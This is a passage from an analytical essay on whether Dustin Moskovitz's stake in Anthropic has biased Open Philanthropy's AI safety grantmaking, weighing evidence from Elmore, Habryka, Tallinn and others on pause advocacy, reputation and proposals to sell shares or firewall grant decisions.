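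The group also counts $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient Giving, though many of those were unrelated to AI. It says Moskovitz's organisation has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. Those donations may explain why Republicans distrust the network, but they are not evidence that anyone chose grants to raise Anthropic's share price. The group itself reports that President Trump blacklisted Anthropic from federal agencies, which weighs against the claim that the company has captured its regulators.

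### Telling a financial motive from a sincere belief

Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, including OpenAI in 2017 and CSET in 2019. Berger told Smith that its interest in the field began about ten years ago, when it "seemed a lot weirder". Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic therefore cannot explain why the programme started, though it could have influenced what the programme funded after 2021. His investing in Anthropic while also funding AI safety is weak evidence of a financial motive, because a sincere fear of dangerous AI would explain both.

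The early policy grants would have been a poor way to make money. Someone who owned about 1 per cent of Anthropic would gain one dollar for every hundred that the grants added to its value. The grants would have had to add $1.55 billion to the value of a two-year-old company for that owner to earn back the $15.5 million that went to RAND in 2023. Anthropic is now worth around $2 trillion, so a rise of less than a tenth of one per cent would recover the same amount. A financial motive is therefore much more plausible for grants made today than for those Politico investigated, even though any profit would now go to a nonprofit.

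The most useful evidence comes from policies on which Anthropic and the groups Coefficient Giving funds disagree. One is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The Bull Moose Project complains that the nonprofits around Anthropic oppose preemption, but Anthropic itself drafted a federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the leaked draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing". It would be strange for grants meant to serve Anthropic to support opposition to something the company asked Congress for.

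A better test would compare Open Philanthropy's grants before and after 2021 with those of AI safety donors who own no shares in any lab. If Open Philanthropy's grants shifted towards rules that help Anthropic, or away from groups that want to restrict it, and the other donors' grants did not, that would suggest a bias. It would not show that money was the reason, since Moskovitz may have invested in Anthropic because he thought it safer than its rivals, and may favour it for the same reason.

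## Whether the stake makes AI safety groups go easy on Anthropic

Bass thinks that Moskovitz's money pays for too much alarm about AI, but critics inside the AI safety movement usually make the opposite complaint. Some people on the EA Forum and LessWrong suspect that it pays for too little, at least about Anthropic. They say that Coefficient Giving and its grantees go easy on the company while pressing harder on OpenAI, and that they avoid campaigns to pause AI development.

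### Donors that groups hope to have

In 2025 an EA Forum commenter who posts as Jason argued that the whole EA movement had a conflict of interest. Jason was replying to another commenter's estimate that people aligned with EA held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Jason said a movement can no longer claim to be neutral about a company when it believes its allies own that much of the company and hopes they will spend the money on the movement's causes.

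Groups might soften their criticism of Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly or tilt their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. A group that expects to apply for Anthropic money next year can decide to leave out a critical paragraph without any donor asking. Jason wrote that even if every group resisted the temptation, outsiders who knew about the shares would expect the movement to prove that its proposals were untainted, and OpenAI would have good reason to keep reminding them of the shares.

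Moskovitz's stake is a small part of any incentive to go easy on Anthropic. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. It used a Forbes estimate of their holdings to put the pledges at $37.8 billion, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the pledges would be worth roughly $150 billion after dilution, about twelve times the estimate for Moskovitz's stake. Even if the nonprofit that holds his shares sold them all, groups hoping for gifts from Anthropic's founders would have almost as much reason as before to avoid offending them.

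The evidence that groups go easy on Anthropic is anecdotal. One newcomer to LessWrong mentioned hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies, for fear of hurting Anthropic. Better evidence would be hard to find because unpublished criticism leaves no public record.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who was on Anthropic's board in 2023, tried to show that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees do publicly criticise frontier labs. Posting as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he shared examples that a colleague had collected. He corrected the list because it included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. He called the list a convenience sample, so it cannot show whether Anthropic gets as much criticism as OpenAI. Transformer is also an example, since its March article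 repeated an accusation that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, serves Anthropic's interests.

### The refusal to fund a campaign for a pause

The accusation came from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, posted on the EA Forum at the end of 2025, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy. She said she now knew it was because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests".

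She did not say what the reasons were or how she had discovered the real one, and her explanation has changed. In 2023 she wrote on Twitter that many EA institutions avoided pause advocacy because it could lose them influence with the AI companies. In a 2024 fundraising appeal, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, her group said that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons". These explanations can overlap, but a funder with no shares could also want access to the labs or fear a political row.

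Even if Elmore is right about the motive, it may not have come from Moskovitz. Karnofsky, who then directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy, had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. But he has said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, so his household's wealth alone is not a very convincing explanation either.

In a 2024 post, Muehlhauser answered complaints of this kind in general terms, saying that Open Philanthropy turns down most of what it sees, for many different reasons. Another of his posts may explain this refusal better. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably kill or disempower everyone if built under anything close to current conditions, and he wants people who believe this to argue it loudly. But he also thinks most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working for years behind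 the scenes. Someone with that opinion could turn down a protest group whatever Anthropic's shares were worth. However, someone who has sat on Anthropic's board might be expected to hold that opinion, so it does not settle whether the stake influenced the refusal.

Tallinn, Anthropic's lead investor, is a more informative case. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Elmore named both organisations among her funders in the comments under her post. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000, nearly half of the $440,000 that Elmore expected her group to spend in a year. Tallinn has therefore helped to pay for a campaign that would halt Anthropic's main work. His example shows that owning the shares does not force a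 funder to refuse such a group, though Moskovitz might have reacted differently.

In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), a donor listed PauseAI US and Palisade Research among his five favourite candidates. An Open Philanthropy employee pointed out that the organisation had just recommended a grant to Palisade. The donor wrote that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing existential risk.

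### Reputation as a rival explanation

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, agrees that Open Philanthropy avoids too much, but he mainly blames Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In a podcast interview, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he said that this concern grew around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka is not a neutral witness, since Open Philanthropy had cut much of Lightcone's funding. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

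The best evidence for his view is that in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of smaller fields, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and by default stopped entering new ones. Berger said, for example, that it would not fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. A commenter on the announcement added work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, where cuts would not affect Anthropic's share price.

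Moskovitz defended the decision in comments that now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account. He rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description. He wrote that his energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than his money, and that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also thought that explaining particular decisions only gave critics more to attack. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quotes him as saying he would "choose to be less legible instead".

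That choice makes it hard for outsiders to tell one motive from another. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was a factor in the 2024 withdrawal, but the withdrawal shows how a bias towards the company could spread if Moskovitz had one. When his preferences changed, Open Philanthropy lost its main source of money for work that some of its staff still believed in. He acknowledged "a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and offered to reduce.

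Habryka also explained, on LessWrong in 2024, why Open Philanthropy's grantees could criticize OpenAI more harshly. Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but it still had a relationship with Anthropic. Habryka thought a grantee could safely mix praise with criticism of Anthropic, but took a small risk by telling the company that it was harmful or should stop. This is close to the pattern Elmore complains of, except that Habryka attributes it to social ties rather than money. The timing fits his explanation better, because he thought Open Philanthropy had become more relaxed about such criticism even as Moskovitz's shares were becoming more valuable.

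Some of his other guesses have not held up. He doubted, though with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could get money from Open Philanthropy, but its large grant came about a year later. In October 2025, Good Ventures also became open again to work on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups.

### Whether buying shares is an endorsement

A LessWrong essay in 2025 accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI development while claiming to put safety first, and criticised the donors who had backed them. According to the essay, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. One investor replied in the comments. He was evidently Tallinn, since the essay's author addressed him as a funder of the Series A alongside Moskovitz and asked him about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

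The author told Tallinn that investing in an AI company can reasonably look like endorsing its existence, and can make it socially harder to speak out against the company later. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real concern. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent advocates of halting frontier development. Wei Dai, a veteran LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans. He also feared becoming biased in its favour "in my thoughts and speech". Moskovitz's critics are therefore raising a concern that at least one potential investor acted on at the time.

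Investors do sometimes criticize the company, however. In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed in Anthropic for not signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be working on something so dangerous, though he also called the company far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. Moskovitz's call for the labs to slow down came three years later, after the couple had given their shares away.

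The essay suggested that investors publish their worries about a company before buying into it, so that job applicants could read them and executives would have to answer them. Such a statement from 2021 would be better evidence of Moskovitz's motives than anything he has said since.

### Investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety

Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz's was similar. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not. On this view, his investment added little to the AI race, and the profits would go to safety work instead of to people who did not care about it. He had told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care".

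AI safety donors were prominent in Anthropic's Series A, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who put in $500 million through his crypto exchange FTX about a year later, was also an EA donor. This seems odd if venture capitalists were as keen to invest as Tallinn says, but the list of investors does not show whom the founders turned away. Tallinn says the founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy, and he thought they might even have got a better price elsewhere. The essay's author largely conceded the point, accepting that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

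If Tallinn is right about what the founders wanted, though, the safety-minded investors probably did more for Anthropic than the argument about replaceable money implies. A venture fund could have replaced their money but not their reputation for safety. They let Anthropic start without commercial backers, and Tallinn conceded that their names may have helped it recruit its first staff.

If someone else would have bought the shares, Moskovitz did not speed up AI by buying them, but he still had a conflict of interest.

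Tallinn also argues that his donations grow with his wealth, and that the world needs them most if AI advances quickly. Shares in an AI company then work as a kind of insurance. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Anthropic stock, which would triple if AI raced ahead and halve if progress stalled. It would have $30 billion to spend in the dangerous case and $5 billion in the safer one. With cash, it would have $10 billion in either case. But the foundation's financial interest in Anthropic would be largest when its judgement of Anthropic mattered most. It could get some of the same insurance from shares in chipmakers or a broad technology fund, whose value depends much less on how its grantees treat any one lab.

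The investment is also of little use as insurance if the money comes too late. Tallinn admitted that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he could not easily turn his holdings into cash. Anthropic's stock market listing removes most of that difficulty, which had been the simplest excuse for not selling.

### Selling the shares

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky explained on the EA Forum why his wife was not planning to sell all her shares in AI companies. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that selling or giving away the shares could affect how the company was governed because they carried important voting rights. He added that a sale would do little about his conflict of interest, because he was married to the company's president and could not claim to be impartial about it.

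Little of this applies to Moskovitz. His stake carries almost no voting power, and his role as a board observer carried none. An observer who sells could lose the seat, since companies often grant such seats only to investors who keep a minimum holding, but Moskovitz appears to have left the role already. Karnofsky's point about impartiality supports selling in Moskovitz's case. A sale would remove the main financial link between Moskovitz's philanthropy and Anthropic, whereas Karnofsky would still be married to the company's president after a sale.

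Moskovitz's access to the company may also have achieved little. One LessWrong commenter recalled that Moskovitz had sincerely believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the commenter raised this with Anthropic employees, some said it had never been an explicit commitment. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, an early investor who at some point attended board meetings had misunderstood one of the most important facts about the company.

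The better reasons to keep the shares are the insurance argument and the chance that a higher price will pay for more grants. Both reasons concern only the money the shares could bring in, and they don't reassure people who doubt the funder's neutrality.

### Separating Moskovitz from the grants

Jason suggested a firewall between funders with ties to Anthropic and the people who choose grants. Open Philanthropy's disclosure rule does not provide one, since the rule does not apply to donors. Under a firewall, Moskovitz would take no part in decisions about groups that test, criticise or campaign against AI labs, and those groups would know this.

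Groups can also protect themselves by refusing the money, but this can leave less from other donors for everyone else. Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR and the Alignment Research Center had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. He said they therefore took a very large share of what other donors gave, which left Open Philanthropy with even more influence over the rest of the field.

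Good Ventures would avoid that problem if it endowed an independent grantmaker with one large gift and kept no say over how it was spent. A group could then attack Anthropic without worrying about next year's grant. A commenter proposed this after the 2024 withdrawal. Moskovitz replied that he had once suggested it himself, but his team had persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for the grants. That is a good objection if the aim is to protect his reputation, but it is a weak reason not to free grantees from his interests. In the same discussion he wrote that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, though he is still a member.
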